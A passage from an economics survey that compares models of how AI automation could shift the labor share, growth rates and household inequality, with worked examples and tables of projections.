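| Machines improve as in the computer industry: growth rate in 2040 | – | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| The same: income in 2040 compared with steady growth | – | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |

The slow path barely changes, but the fast path changes a great deal. In the March draft, income on the fast path becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The fast path also starts with income per person growing more than 4 percent a year, about twice the American trend, so it already overstates growth in the 2020s.

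Under the slow version, the three outcomes produce almost the same path of output for about 75 years. A forecaster could therefore match decades of growth data and still not know whether the labor share will end at zero, at 100 percent, or near its present level. The historical data do not determine what happens to the hardest tasks, so Jones and Tonetti try three values.

In the third outcome, growth accelerates while the capital share stays close to 38 percent, which is consistent with a fixed-share forecast. But the share is stable because of the mathematical form that Jones and Tonetti chose for the difficulty of tasks. They report that some other forms with the same long-run pattern of automation lead to either finite or explosive growth, so it would be unwise to treat the constant share as a finding about AI.

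### Criticism of the weak-link assumption

Coey (2026) observes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that weak links explain much of the disagreement between economists and AI developers. Bayesian Investor challenges the assumption in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, arguing that the task elasticity stops mattering for labor once people no longer do the tasks that limit output. Bayesian Investor predicts robots as capable as a typical person around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest simulation.

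The argument about elasticity is correct, and Jones and Tonetti's model implies it, since growth in the model explodes once machines do everything. The timing is much less certain. Bayesian Investor relies on AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks and assumes that physical tasks will follow. Bayesian Investor also points out that the data behind the simulations end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect recent AI. This is a fair criticism of the slow version, but the fast version already assumes a sharp break with the past.

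Growth could also explode while some bottlenecks remain. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which this happens if task automation advances fast enough. In a working paper, Jones (2026) argues instead that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

The results depend heavily on the task elasticity, σ_T. The March draft uses 0.3, while Bayesian Investor gives 0.2 for the version with 13 percent growth. A lower elasticity alone would slow growth, so other inputs must also have changed. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines did 95 percent of today's work at no cost, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of 20^(σ_T/(1 − σ_T)). That factor is 2.1 at an elasticity of 0.2, 3.6 at 0.3 and 20 at 0.5. All three elasticities are compatible with published estimates.

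The results are also sensitive to the past rate of automation, which Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines did in each decade. They put it at 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks a year in private business. By their approximate formula, the feedback between ideas and automation becomes strong enough for explosive growth at 1.75 percent. No survey of tasks by a language model can be precise enough to distinguish these two rates, so the slow version is weak evidence about whether growth eventually explodes, though its prediction of a slow start is more robust.

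A simpler calculation in the same paper can also mislead. Jones and Tonetti find that GDP would rise by less than 20 percent if AI did all cognitive work, which is worth a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. But they hold everything else constant, so the displaced workers produce nothing. If those workers all moved into the remaining human tasks and doubled the labor there, GDP would rise by 48 percent. The labor share would fall from 67 to 17 percent and the average wage by 63 percent, because twice as many people would be working alongside the same machines. Weak links therefore protect workers only if the machines that complement them become plentiful too. The actual declines would be smaller and partly temporary, because firms would give some machine tasks back to people and investors would add capital.

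### Explosive growth with a constant labor share

Explosive growth can leave the labor share constant in two exact cases. One is Trammell and Korinek's economy of self-replicating machines and Cobb-Douglas consumer goods. If a fraction *s* of capital builds new capital and δ wears out each year,

growth of capital = *s*A − δ

consumption = [(1 − *s*)K]^α L^(1−α)

Consumption grows at α times the rate of capital. If A is constant, this growth is rapid but exponential, and it becomes faster than exponential only if A rises. In either case, workers receive 1 − α of consumer spending. Their share of total income is lower, because total income also includes the value of new machines, but that share stays constant as long as *s* does. If α is 0.4 and half of all capital is used to build more capital, workers receive 60 percent of consumer spending and 43 percent of total income.

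In the long run, an elasticity slightly above 1 in consumer goods sends the labor share to zero, and one slightly below 1 makes labor the bottleneck again. But this can take a very long time. If the capital used for consumer goods grew a thousandfold, which takes 38 years at 20 percent a year, labor's share of consumer spending would fall from 60 to 44 percent at an elasticity of 1.1 and rise to 76 percent at 0.9. A forecaster who assumed a constant share would be wrong in both cases, but by much less than if capital and labor were perfect substitutes.

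The other case comes from research. Suppose that production stays Cobb-Douglas, with capital's exponent α, and that the growth rate of technology is proportional to

technology^(−β) × capital^ξ

where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find and ξ how much capital contributes to research. More technology raises output, output pays for more capital, and capital speeds up research. Growth explodes, with infinite output in finite time, if ξ exceeds β(1 − α). Workers still receive 1 − α of income at every moment.

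Whether this could happen depends on how hard ideas are to find. The estimates for the whole economy cited by Trammell and Korinek imply a β of about 3 if doubling all research inputs doubles the pace of research. With α at 0.4, ξ would have to exceed 1.8, which is impossible because capital alone cannot contribute more than all inputs together. For software, the evidence implies a β below 1, and a ξ of 0.6 would be enough. A forecaster who expects explosive growth from automated research therefore cannot infer from that alone that the labor share will collapse, because the collapse comes from machines replacing people in production.

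### When land or another fixed factor claims the income

Machines that can do all human work still need space, energy and materials. Trammell and Korinek combine capital and labor into one input, F, and add a fixed factor, which they call land:

Y = A × F(K, L)^m × land^(1−m)

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, so land always receives the fraction 1 − m of income. They put the present share of natural resources below 5 percent. If land keeps 5 percent and machines can replace people, the capital share rises to 95 percent and the labor share falls to zero. Land also prevents faster-than-exponential growth if A grows at a constant rate. Output still grows 1/(1 − m) times as fast as A, so with a land share of 5 percent, technical progress of 1 percent a year produces growth of 20 percent a year.

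If land is a gross complement to everything else, it eventually limits output, and its owners' share of income tends to 100 percent while the capital and labor shares both go to zero. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a starting share of 5 percent, landowners would receive half of all income once the combined input of capital and labor had grown 19-fold, and 84 percent once it had grown 100-fold. If land is a gross substitute, its share tends to zero.

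Trammell and Korinek doubt that natural resources will halt growth soon. The share of income going to natural resources is not noticeably rising, and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. This argument is sound about physical limits but weaker about income over the next few decades. Bayesian Investor expects energy to become one of the main bottlenecks after human labor, and the owners of power plants and suitable sites could collect high rents long before energy use nears the limit set by sunlight.

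A fixed factor also makes falling wages more likely. In the Cobb-Douglas case with perfect substitution, improvements that apply only to machines reduce the wage, because people and machines crowd the same land. With imperfect substitution, the wage rises if m exceeds ρ, the substitution parameter between capital and labor. At a land share of 5 percent, the wage rises for any elasticity of substitution below 20. So these improvements lower wages only if machines are almost exact replacements for people, or if land's share is much larger than it is today.

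## From the labor share to household incomes

A fall in the labor share widens inequality between households only because some depend on pay more than others. A group's share of income is its fraction of all pay times the labor share, plus its fraction of all capital income times the capital share, as in the invented country earlier.

Distributional national accounts divide all of national income among households, including income that never appears on a tax return, such as profits that companies retain. In *Distributional National Accounts* (2018), Piketty, Saez and Zucman estimated that the top tenth received 47 percent of American income in 2014 before taxes and transfers and 39 percent after them. Other economists allocate unreported income differently and find less concentration at the top.

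### The top tenth when the labor share falls

To apply the formula, a forecaster has to split that 47 percent into pay and capital income. The wealthiest tenth of households held about 71 percent of American wealth in 2023. If they also receive 71 percent of capital income, and the labor share is 60 percent, they must earn 31 percent of all pay. This calibration is rough because the wealthiest tenth and the highest-income tenth are not exactly the same households.

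The table lowers the labor share to 45 percent, close to its level in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for 2030, and then changes pay and ownership.

| Case | Labor share | Top tenth's part of pay | Top tenth's part of capital income | Top tenth's income share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60% | 31% | 71% | 47% |
| Only the labor share falls | 45% | 31% | 71% | 53% |
| Ownership also concentrates | 45% | 31% | 80% | 58% |
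| Ownership also spreads | 45% | 31% | 60% | 47% |
| High earners also lose pay | 45% | 20% | 71% | 48% |
| High earners also gain pay | 45% | 40% | 71% | 57% |
| High earners lose pay, ownership concentrates | 45% | 20% | 80% | 53% |

On its own, the lower labor share raises the top tenth's income share by six percentage points. Moving 11 percent of capital income to everyone else would cancel that increase. As the labor share falls, the distribution of income depends more on who owns capital and less on differences in pay, so a forecaster who expects a large fall should put more effort into estimating who will own the capital than who will earn what.

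The result depends on the top tenth's separate shares of capital income and pay, not just their share of total income today. If they received 93 percent of capital income and only 16 percent of pay, they would still start with 47 percent of total income, but the same fall in the labor share would raise their share to 58 percent.

The new capital income may also go to different people than existing capital income does. According to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest tenth of American households own 93 percent of household-held public stock. If the 15 percentage points of income that workers lose were all divided among shareholders in that proportion, and the distribution of existing capital income didn't change, the top tenth would receive 56 percent of income instead of 53.

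Depreciation has to be subtracted from GDP, because money that replaces worn-out machines is nobody's income. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI, but Americans' income after depreciation is only about 27 percent higher, assuming they own all of the capital. With the calibration above, the top tenth's income rises by nearly half and everyone else's by about 14 percent, almost all of it from capital. A fixed-share forecast would show both groups' incomes rising by 32 percent.

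### When AI displaces high earners

Earlier automation mostly replaced low-paid routine work, but AI may reduce the top tenth's share of total pay. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examines 28,588 British employees in a survey that records both income and assets. It ranks occupations by how far AI can reproduce the abilities each one needs, and defines exposed occupations as the highest-ranked ones that together make up 30 percent of all hours worked. About 60 percent of workers at the 90th percentile of income are in exposed occupations, compared with 15 percent at the 10th percentile. The highest earners also own the most wealth and hold a larger proportion of it in stocks and other risky assets.

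The three economists put these figures into the model of Moll and colleagues, in which automation permanently raises the return on capital. Each percentile of the income distribution forms its own sector, and AI takes over more tasks in the exposed ones. They assume that AI will raise the capital share by 5.5 percentage points between 2014 and 2048, as much as automation did between 1980 and 2014.

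The table shows changes in the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The changes are in hundredths.

| | Past automation | AI of the same size | AI that also helps exposed workers | AI when firms choose how much to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share | +5.5 | +5.5 | +5.5 | +10.2 |
| Wage Gini | +2.05 | −1.73 | −0.22 | −3.91 |
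| Wealth Gini | +6.89 | +7.18 | +7.16 | +13.67 |
| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |
| Average wage | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | −0.5% |

In the second column, high earners' pay falls and low earners' pay rises, so wages become more equal. But the highest earners gain more from capital than they lose in pay, so their total income rises.

The third column allows for AI making some workers more valuable. Rockall and colleagues use a measure of how well each occupation complements AI, which generally rises with income. They give the occupations that score higher more weight in production, and because the weights must add up to one, part of that increase comes from the weight of low-paid work. This change removes almost all of the improvement in wage inequality.

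In the last column, firms adopt AI only where it saves more than it costs. Replacing expensive workers saves the most, so firms adopt much more AI than in the other versions, and the capital share rises almost twice as much. A forecaster who based the amount of automation on the past would miss this response.

The two inequality results depend on different assumptions. Wages become more equal because the model treats exposure as displacement and doesn't let anyone change occupation. Displaced lawyers and analysts would look for other work and could hold down pay in the occupations they enter. Wealth becomes less equal partly because the model lets only a tenth of households invest in capital. The rest can hold only bonds, so they gain nothing directly when the return on capital rises. This restriction reflects real limits on access to investments, but it makes higher wealth inequality close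 to unavoidable, so the size of the increase is less informative than its direction.

### Inequality after full automation

If the labor share falls to zero, all income comes from capital, so a group's share of income equals its share of capital income. For the top tenth of Americans, that would be 71 percent if capital income is distributed like total wealth, or 93 percent if it is distributed like public stock.

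Trammell and Patel make the same comparison with Gini coefficients. They put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

They consider stock ownership a better guide to the future than total wealth. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a modest house contributes nothing to building robots or running data centers. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Ownership of young private companies is even more concentrated, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

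Full automation would therefore raise income inequality even if everyone's share of the capital stock stayed the same. Trammell and Patel argue that inequality would then keep rising. It would settle at a high level, perhaps a Gini of 0.95, only if everyone faced the same tax rate, had no wealth shocks, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. Historically, the rich have saved more of their income and earned higher returns. Their saving has limited income inequality by lowering returns and raising wages, but it would no longer do so under full automation.

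The gap widens faster when capital earns a higher return, so a difference in saving rates that matters little today could dominate the distribution of capital within a generation. In a simple example, nobody earns wages, the richest tenth of families own 71 percent of capital and save 60 percent of their income, and everyone else saves 50 percent. At a net return of 6.5 percent, the richest tenth's capital grows only 0.65 percentage points a year faster than other people's, and it takes about 250 years for them to own 92 percent. If machines instead earn 70 percent of their cost each year and lose 5 percent to wear, as in the earlier example of perfect substitution, the difference in growth rates is seven points and the same change takes about 30 years.

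Higher returns for the rich would add to this. Between 1980 and 2010, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, which Piketty attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Fast-growing private companies are often open only to founders, early employees and large investors. Trammell and Patel expect access to remain limited because small investors struggle to value a company whose main asset is secret technology. But they allow that AI could make such companies easier to value or make pooling small savings cheaper.

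New companies currently reduce the advantage of inherited wealth, because a founder without a family fortune can take customers from established firms and become richer than their owners. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover among the rich to end when AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs, since whoever owns those systems will collect the profits.

Their argument is convincing about the direction of change under full automation. The claim that inequality grows without limit depends on a much stronger assumption, that the same families, or the trusts that hold their money, will keep saving more than others for generations. Heavy spending by heirs, wars or confiscation could stop that growth. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, identifies another implicit assumption, that governments will respect private property indefinitely and at any scale.

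### Albrecht's objections

Albrecht doubts that the labor share will reach zero, because the return on capital would always have to cover depreciation plus the return savers require. If AI equipment loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers require a 3 percent return, every additional machine must earn at least 33 percent of its cost a year, however many machines already exist.

The machines in the example above earn 70 percent, which would exceed this hurdle, while today's capital earns about 11 percent before depreciation. But obsolescence is a weaker obstacle to accumulation than Albrecht suggests. Machines become obsolete because newer ones are cheaper or better, so each dollar of saving buys more productive capacity. If machine prices keep falling and each machine's output keeps its value, earnings per dollar invested will eventually exceed any fixed hurdle. A better reason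 to expect accumulation to stop is diminishing returns from land, energy or human work that people still want.

The inequality forecast does not depend on the labor share reaching zero. If the capital share stopped at 70 percent, as in Albrecht's example, and pay and ownership were distributed as they are today, the top tenth would receive 59 percent of income.

Albrecht also thinks that labor's share can fall to zero only if labor becomes worthless or capital grows without bound. In a clarification dated the day after Albrecht's post, Trammell and Patel explain that by full automation they mean that production no longer needs people and that capital is abundant. People might still work, and their wages could be very high, so Trammell and Patel are relying on abundant capital rather than worthless labor.

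### Who bears a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel's main proposal for limiting inequality is a progressive global tax on capital. Such a tax could change output, so a forecaster can't just redistribute the capital income in a forecast made without it. Albrecht argues that workers would bear the tax in the long run. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they invest less until the return before tax has risen enough to compensate them. Firms then use less capital, and wages fall. Because the tax is global, owners couldn't avoid it by moving their money abroad, but they could still consume the money instead of investing it.

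In a Cobb-Douglas economy with an output of 100 and a labor share of 60 percent, a tax that raises the cost of using capital by 10 percent lowers both output and wages by about 6 percent if the supply of capital is perfectly elastic. Workers lose 3.7 and the tax raises 3.4, so workers end up slightly worse off even if they receive all the revenue. If the supply of capital is less elastic, capital owners bear part of the tax and workers can end up better off.

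Albrecht points to a tension, since the same strong response of saving to returns that lets capital accumulate explosively also makes capital shrink when governments tax it. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth more than it does today, because capital alone would be driving growth. Take the economy where 70 percent of income goes to the owners of machines, who reinvest half of it. If the government taxes capital income at 20 percent and gives the revenue to people who spend it, the growth of capital falls from 30 to 23 percent a year. After ten years, the capital stock is more than 40 percent smaller than it would have been without the tax.

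In a note for economists added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel describe an alternative that avoids this loss in a simple model of capital-driven growth. The government taxes all consumption at a flat rate and pays everyone an equal amount. Because the rate is the same every year, people gain nothing by consuming now instead of later. This could equalize living standards, but ownership would keep concentrating. Trammell and Patel favor taxing capital because they also want to keep political power widely spread.

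These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mainly address different periods. Albrecht considers the decades when most households still live on wages, so a fall in pay could cancel much of what the tax redistributes. Trammell and Patel look further ahead, to an economy in which there would be little pay left to lose.

Rockall and colleagues simulate a 15 percent capital tax that funds equal payments to everyone, using their model with adoption decisions. Compared with the same AI economy without the tax, the wealth Gini falls by 3.74 points, and the Gini for wages plus payments by 3.44. Output falls by 26.9 percent and average wages by 11.8 percent. The output and wage figures are hard to reconcile. Total wages in this model equal output times the labor share, which rises by only 1.6 points, so wages should fall by about 25 percent if the output figure is right. The simulation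 supports the claim that the tax would reduce both inequality and output, but not any particular estimate of how much output would be lost for a given reduction in inequality.

### Owners who are not rich households

The formula divides all capital income among a country's households. Pension funds, governments and foreigners complicate that step.

Pensions give many middle-income households a claim on capital, but whether those households gain from higher returns depends on the type of plan. Members of a defined-contribution plan own the investments, so they receive the gains. A defined-benefit plan promises a fixed payment, so the gains go to the employer or government that guarantees it. Rockall and colleagues therefore count only defined-contribution pensions among the assets that would benefit from AI.

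The other nine tenths would need 40 percent of capital income to keep the top tenth's income share at 47 percent if the labor share were 45 percent, and 53 percent if it were zero. They receive about 29 percent in the calibration above. Pensions are unlikely to close the gap if wages disappear, because people build them up by saving from their pay. Trammell and Patel point out that young people without wages would depend on what their parents gave them.

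Public ownership of capital can change households' shares of income without changing factor shares. If a government fund held a fifth of all capital and paid every household the same dividend, the top tenth would receive 10 percent of the fund's income, rather than the 71 percent they would receive if that capital were privately owned in today's proportions. With a labor share of 45 percent, their share of total income would be 46 percent, slightly below today's. A 20 percent tax on capital income, paid out equally to all households, would produce the same division if nobody changed their behavior. But a tax lowers the return on private saving, while a fund can invest on the same terms as other owners. How the government acquires the capital also matters, since buying it at market prices would require taxes or borrowing.

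Foreign ownership can make a fall in the labor share irrelevant to domestic inequality. Suppose a country has a labor share of 60 percent, and foreign companies build data centers there that raise its GDP from 100 to 150. If the companies receive the entire increase and wages don't change, the labor share of GDP falls to 40 percent. A forecaster who applied the formula to GDP would predict that the top tenth's share rises from 47 to 55 percent, even though no resident's income changed.

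The inequality would appear between countries instead. Poor countries have been able to catch up partly because imported equipment makes their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect that once machines can replace workers everywhere, incomes per person will stay roughly proportional to the capital that each country's residents started with. Natural resources would help some countries, but resource owners receive only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

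### Profits and the pay of a few

Some of the income that economists assign to capital is monopoly profit rather than a return on capital. A company with a patent or a natural monopoly can charge more than its costs, even when those costs include a normal return on its equipment. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell includes goods sold by monopolies among those that could stay scarce after machines become abundant. Building more data centers does not erode this profit if competitors are not allowed to use them to make the same product.

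A forecaster should therefore treat pure profit separately when estimating who receives capital income and how taxing it affects wages. Pure profit goes to the owners of particular companies, so a measure of total wealth that includes houses and bonds is a poor guide to who receives it. A tax on profit above the normal return does not raise the cost of using capital, so Albrecht's argument about wages does not apply, though the tax could discourage the kind of research that led to the monopoly.

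The line between pay and profit is also unclear inside companies. A founder's gains from owning shares count as a return on capital, even if they mostly reward the founder's work. Shares granted to employees, however, generally count as pay. If AI companies pay researchers mostly in stock, the labor share could stay steady while the gains go to a small number of people.

The labor share could also stay high in an automated economy without supporting most workers. Trammell considers goods that people value partly because a human makes them, such as concerts. If machine-made goods become so plentiful that people hardly want more of them, spending could shift toward human work, and the labor share could even approach 100 percent. Trammell doubts this, partly because going to a concert takes time away from machine-made entertainment, which may be far better. Even if human-made goods keep the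 labor share up, a few top entertainers could receive most of the money. With a labor share of 20 percent and today's pattern of ownership, the top tenth would receive 63 percent of all income if they earned 31 percent of all pay, and 73 percent if they earned 80 percent of all pay.

Demand for human work may also depend on how equally income is distributed. In one of Trammell's examples, people buy machine-made goods first and pay for human services only when their budget exceeds 38 percent of the average, while very rich people spend about five sixths of their budget on human services. The labor share and inequality could then affect each other, so a forecaster who projects the labor share first and then divides it among households would miss the effect of inequality on the labor share.

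In an interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas argues that performers are the wrong model for this kind of work. Patients might pay extra for a doctor to deliver a diagnosis and offer support even if software did everything else, and many ordinary jobs could survive for similar reasons. Imas describes an experiment in which people offered much more for a unique art print when a person had made it than when AI had. When there were 500 copies, offers for the human-made print dropped sharply, but offers for the AI print did not change. If that pattern holds for other goods, no single artist or doctor could serve the whole market without losing the personal connection that customers pay for, so income from human work would be spread across more people than it is among today's star performers. One experiment with art prints is weak evidence about an entire economy, and Imas acknowledges that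 economists lack the data to say how many jobs could survive this way.

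## Published projections compared, and how each depends on the elasticity

Forecasters who let income shares change usually have to choose an elasticity of substitution, and they disagree about which one to use and how large it is. The table compares six projections from earlier sections with four more from 2026. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, 2026) estimates how easily AI replaces skilled workers and their equipment. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) tracks wealth and taxes as robots and AI take over nearly all tasks. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares policies as AI becomes more capable. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) studies an economy where some workers build the AI that competes with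 others.

| Projection | Horizon | Can the labor share move? | Elasticity and its basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 10 years | Yes | None needed for a small productivity gain | Wider gap between capital and labor income |
| Arnon (Penn Wharton) | 2075 | No path given | None | Output only |
| Karger and colleagues, median economist | 2050 | Yes, by judgment | None | Labor share 50%, or 45% with rapid progress |
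| Korinek and colleagues | 2030 | Yes | Tasks: 0.5, from earlier research | Labor share 59.4, 56.1 or 45.2% |
| Jones and Tonetti | 2060 and beyond | Yes | Tasks: 0.3 in the March draft, based on evidence about σ_KL | Labor share ends at 0, about 62 or 100% |
| Yango | Response to 10% more AI capital | Yes | Labor and AI: 2, assumed | Labor share falls by about half a point |
| Luduvice and Pinheiro | Long run | Yes | AI and the bundle of skilled labor and equipment: 0.89, estimated | AI earns 1 to 2.5% of income |
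| Wossnig | 600 periods | Yes | Capital and labor: 0.6, from earlier research; routine and cognitive work: 1.2, assumed | AI's owners collect an eighth of output, or up to nearly half |
| Growiec and colleagues | No date | Yes | People and AI: below or above 1, no number | AI's share or labor's share goes to zero |
| Jackson and Kanik | No date | Not under competition | AI and the workers it replaces: infinite; other inputs: 1, assumed | Pay falls for replaced workers and outpaces GDP for AI builders |

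### What the different elasticities measure

The elasticities in these projections cover different kinds of substitution, so a higher one doesn't necessarily mean that a projection expects AI to replace people to a greater extent. If a client could send a contract to either a lawyer or an AI system, Jackson and Kanik would treat the two as perfect substitutes, and Yango's model would give them an elasticity of 2. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 for the same choice, because their model treats each contract review as a separate input. The Cleveland Fed's 0.89 is the elasticity between AI and the combination of skilled workers and their equipment, so it doesn't describe this choice.

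A task elasticity of 0.5 can also coexist with a much higher capital-labor elasticity. Suppose capital earns 40 percent of income and wages rise by 10 percent relative to the rental price of capital. If every task stays with the same factor, firms use about 5 percent more capital per worker, so σ_KL is 0.5. The higher wage also makes some machines worth buying that were previously too expensive. If firms use them to take over 2 percent of the work people do, capital per worker rises by roughly another 5 percent, and σ_KL is about 1. In general,

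σ_KL = σ_T + (percent of human work automated when the relative wage rises by 1 percent) / capital share

In the example, σ_KL is 0.5 + 0.2/0.4 = 1. If firms automated 4 percent of human work instead of 2, it would be 1.5, although tasks would be no easier to substitute for one another.

Firms need time to buy machines and reorganize work, so σ_KL should be higher over decades than over a few years. The scenarios for 2030 leave out this slower response. Korinek and colleagues assume that technology determines which tasks AI automates and that firms take this as given.

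The value of 0.5 comes from earlier work by Acemoglu and Restrepo, who based it on Anders Humlum's estimate of substitution across three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Substitution across such broad groups is weak evidence about whether customers would switch between human and AI versions of the same service, so it would be reasonable to test values on both sides of 1.

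### The Cleveland Fed's estimate

Luduvice and Pinheiro add AI to an established model of machines and skills. The elasticity of substitution between workers with college degrees and equipment is 0.24, which makes the two strong complements. The elasticity is 0.89 between that pair and AI, and 2.7 between all three and workers without degrees. Buildings and profits receive constant fractions of output, as in a Cobb-Douglas function, so the labor share can change only if the shares of equipment or AI change.

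The data cover the United States from 1963 to 2024, but AI enters the estimation only in 2013, with computers and related hardware as a proxy. The estimate of the elasticity comes mainly from comparing returns. If investors can choose between computers and buildings, both should earn the same after depreciation. The model therefore has to match the returns on computers while AI chips were getting cheaper. Adjusted for computing speed, memory and power use, chip prices fell by 97 percent between 2013 and 2024, or about 27 percent a year.

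The estimate holds up well in the two economists' tests. Starting the AI data in 1995, 2000 or 2005 gives values between 0.89 and 0.92, and repeating the estimation on 500 resampled datasets gives a range of 0.76 to 0.95. The resampling alone can't rule out values above 1, because the search for the best fit began below 1, but a separate check found that higher values fit the data substantially worse. The larger problem is that most computers in these years needed skilled people to operate them, so 0.89 describes past computing hardware well but is weak evidence about AI systems that work alone.

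The next comparison is between the model's long-run results for doubling AI's weight in production and for halving its price. The last row combines the published changes in AI's rental price and quantity and in total output.

| | Start | Double AI's weight | Halve AI's price | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | – | −1.9% | +1.0% | 0.0% |
| AI capital | – | +81% | +89% | +245% |
| College wage as a multiple of other wages | 1.82 | 1.73 | 1.85 | 1.78 |
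| Consumption, workers without degrees | – | −0.7% | +0.4% | 0.0% |
| Consumption, workers with degrees | – | −5.0% | +1.8% | −1.7% |
| Consumption, business owners | – | −0.3% | +0.7% | +1.1% |
| AI's share of income | 1.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.2% |

Halving the price nearly doubles the amount of AI, but AI's share of income falls slightly because its elasticity is below 1. A rough calculation from the published wages and elasticities suggests that the labor share, which starts at 68.4 percent, hardly changes when the price halves and falls by about one percentage point when AI's weight doubles.

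Giving AI a larger role reduces output in the experiment because the weights in the function add up to one. A larger weight on AI therefore means a smaller weight on skilled workers and equipment, which the economy has in much greater supply. A firm free to keep its old methods would not make this change, so the experiment describes managers forcing AI into use too early better than it describes ordinary automation.

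Luduvice and Pinheiro rerun both changes with elasticities of 1.20 and 1.49. The output gain from a lower price shrinks from 1.0 to 0.6 and then 0.4 percent, and the loss from a greater weight grows from 1.9 to 2.0 and then 2.1 percent. They also vary depreciation between 10 and 25 percent a year. The loss then ranges from 1.5 to 2.3 percent, and the gain barely changes.

The elasticity seems unimportant in these tests because AI is a small input and its price only halves. If the price kept falling at the measured 27 percent a year, it would drop by 99 percent in about 15 years. The table applies the model's formula to AI's share of the combined income of AI, skilled workers and equipment, with the price of AI measured relative to the other two.

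| Elasticity | Today | Price down 50% | Price down 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 2.4% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 1.20 | 2.4% | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| 1.49 | 2.4% | 3.3% | 19% |

The highest and lowest elasticities give results about one percentage point apart after a 50 percent fall, but more than 17 points apart after a 99 percent fall. Forecasters using the Cleveland model to look a few years ahead can therefore tolerate an error in the elasticity that would ruin a forecast for 2040.

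### A simulation where AI's owners collect a fixed share

Wossnig simulates 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and foreign investors, and tracks every payment between them. Robots work alongside people on routine tasks, and AI does the same on cognitive tasks. Machines do half the tasks in each group before automation, then rise to about 95 percent of the routine tasks and 99 percent of the cognitive ones.

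Within each group, the elasticity between capital and labor is 0.6, which Wossnig takes from the range in earlier research. Wossnig sets the elasticity between the two groups higher, at 1.2, so that robots and AI replace each other more easily than they replace workers, but cites no estimate for it.

The AI developer also collects a rent, which is income beyond the cost of running the system. Wossnig sets this rent at a quarter of the value added in cognitive work, or about an eighth of total output. This illustrative figure draws on research estimating that the average American markup over marginal cost rose from about 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016, though economists dispute the size of that increase. Leading AI developers were still losing money when Wossnig wrote, so the rent is a guess about a mature market.

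Wossnig's model lets wages and returns respond to automation but holds the AI owner's share fixed, an assumption Wossnig regards as cautious. If developers gain pricing power as AI spreads, the rent rises to a quarter of output, or close to half in the extreme case. In a country that imports its AI, foreigners would then come to own almost all of the capital stock instead of about 70 percent.

The published figures also give a rough upper limit on the labor share in the simpler version of the model, which has one kind of capital and no AI rent. The capital stock grows from about three years of output to between eight and ten. If 5 percent of it wears out each year, owners need 40 to 50 percent of output to replace what wears out. Workers can then receive at most 50 to 60 percent unless owners lose money. An AI rent of an eighth of output would lower that limit to about 38 to 48 percent if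 the capital stock stayed the same size.

Wossnig tests many of the model's parameters together, including those added to represent robots and AI, and finds that wealth inequality depends mainly on how much returns differ between households. When the standard deviation of returns rises from 3 to 5 to 7 percentage points, the richest 1 percent's share of wealth rises from 12 to 24 to 39 percent. The share of national income that goes to AI's owners depends more directly on the assumed markup, which the production elasticities do not determine.

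### AI's income share as a tool and as a replacement

Growiec and colleagues divide production into physical action and thinking. Physical capital, K, includes buildings, robots and computer hardware. Thinking, S, comes from people, H, and from AI:

Y = [αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ]^(1/θ)

S = [βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω]^(1/ω)

They assume that θ is below zero, so thinking and physical capital are complements. The parameter ω is negative while AI is a tool that needs a user, and positive once AI can do every essential task alone. Between those stages, people are still needed for some essential tasks but not others.

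AI's share of income is

(1 − α)(1 − β) × (S/Y)^θ × (AI/S)^ω

If AI stays a tool and grows faster than human thinking, its income share goes to zero, and all income goes to people and physical capital. Under full automation, Growiec and colleagues expect the share of physical capital to rise toward 100 percent. The owners of robots and data centers would then receive nearly all income, and AI software would earn very little, because software would be plentiful and the machines to run it scarce.

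The paper gives no values for θ or ω because it does not aim at quantitative predictions. The next table uses assumed values. The elasticity between people and AI is 0.5 when AI is a tool and 2 when it is a replacement, and the elasticity between thinking and physical capital is 0.5. In the table, AI is assumed to grow a thousandfold while the amount of human thinking stays the same.

| Case | Physical capital | People | AI |
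|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| AI as a tool, capital keeps pace with thinking | 40% | 60% | about 0% |
| AI as a replacement, capital keeps pace | 40% | 15% | 45% |
| AI as a replacement, capital does not grow | 89% | 3% | 8% |

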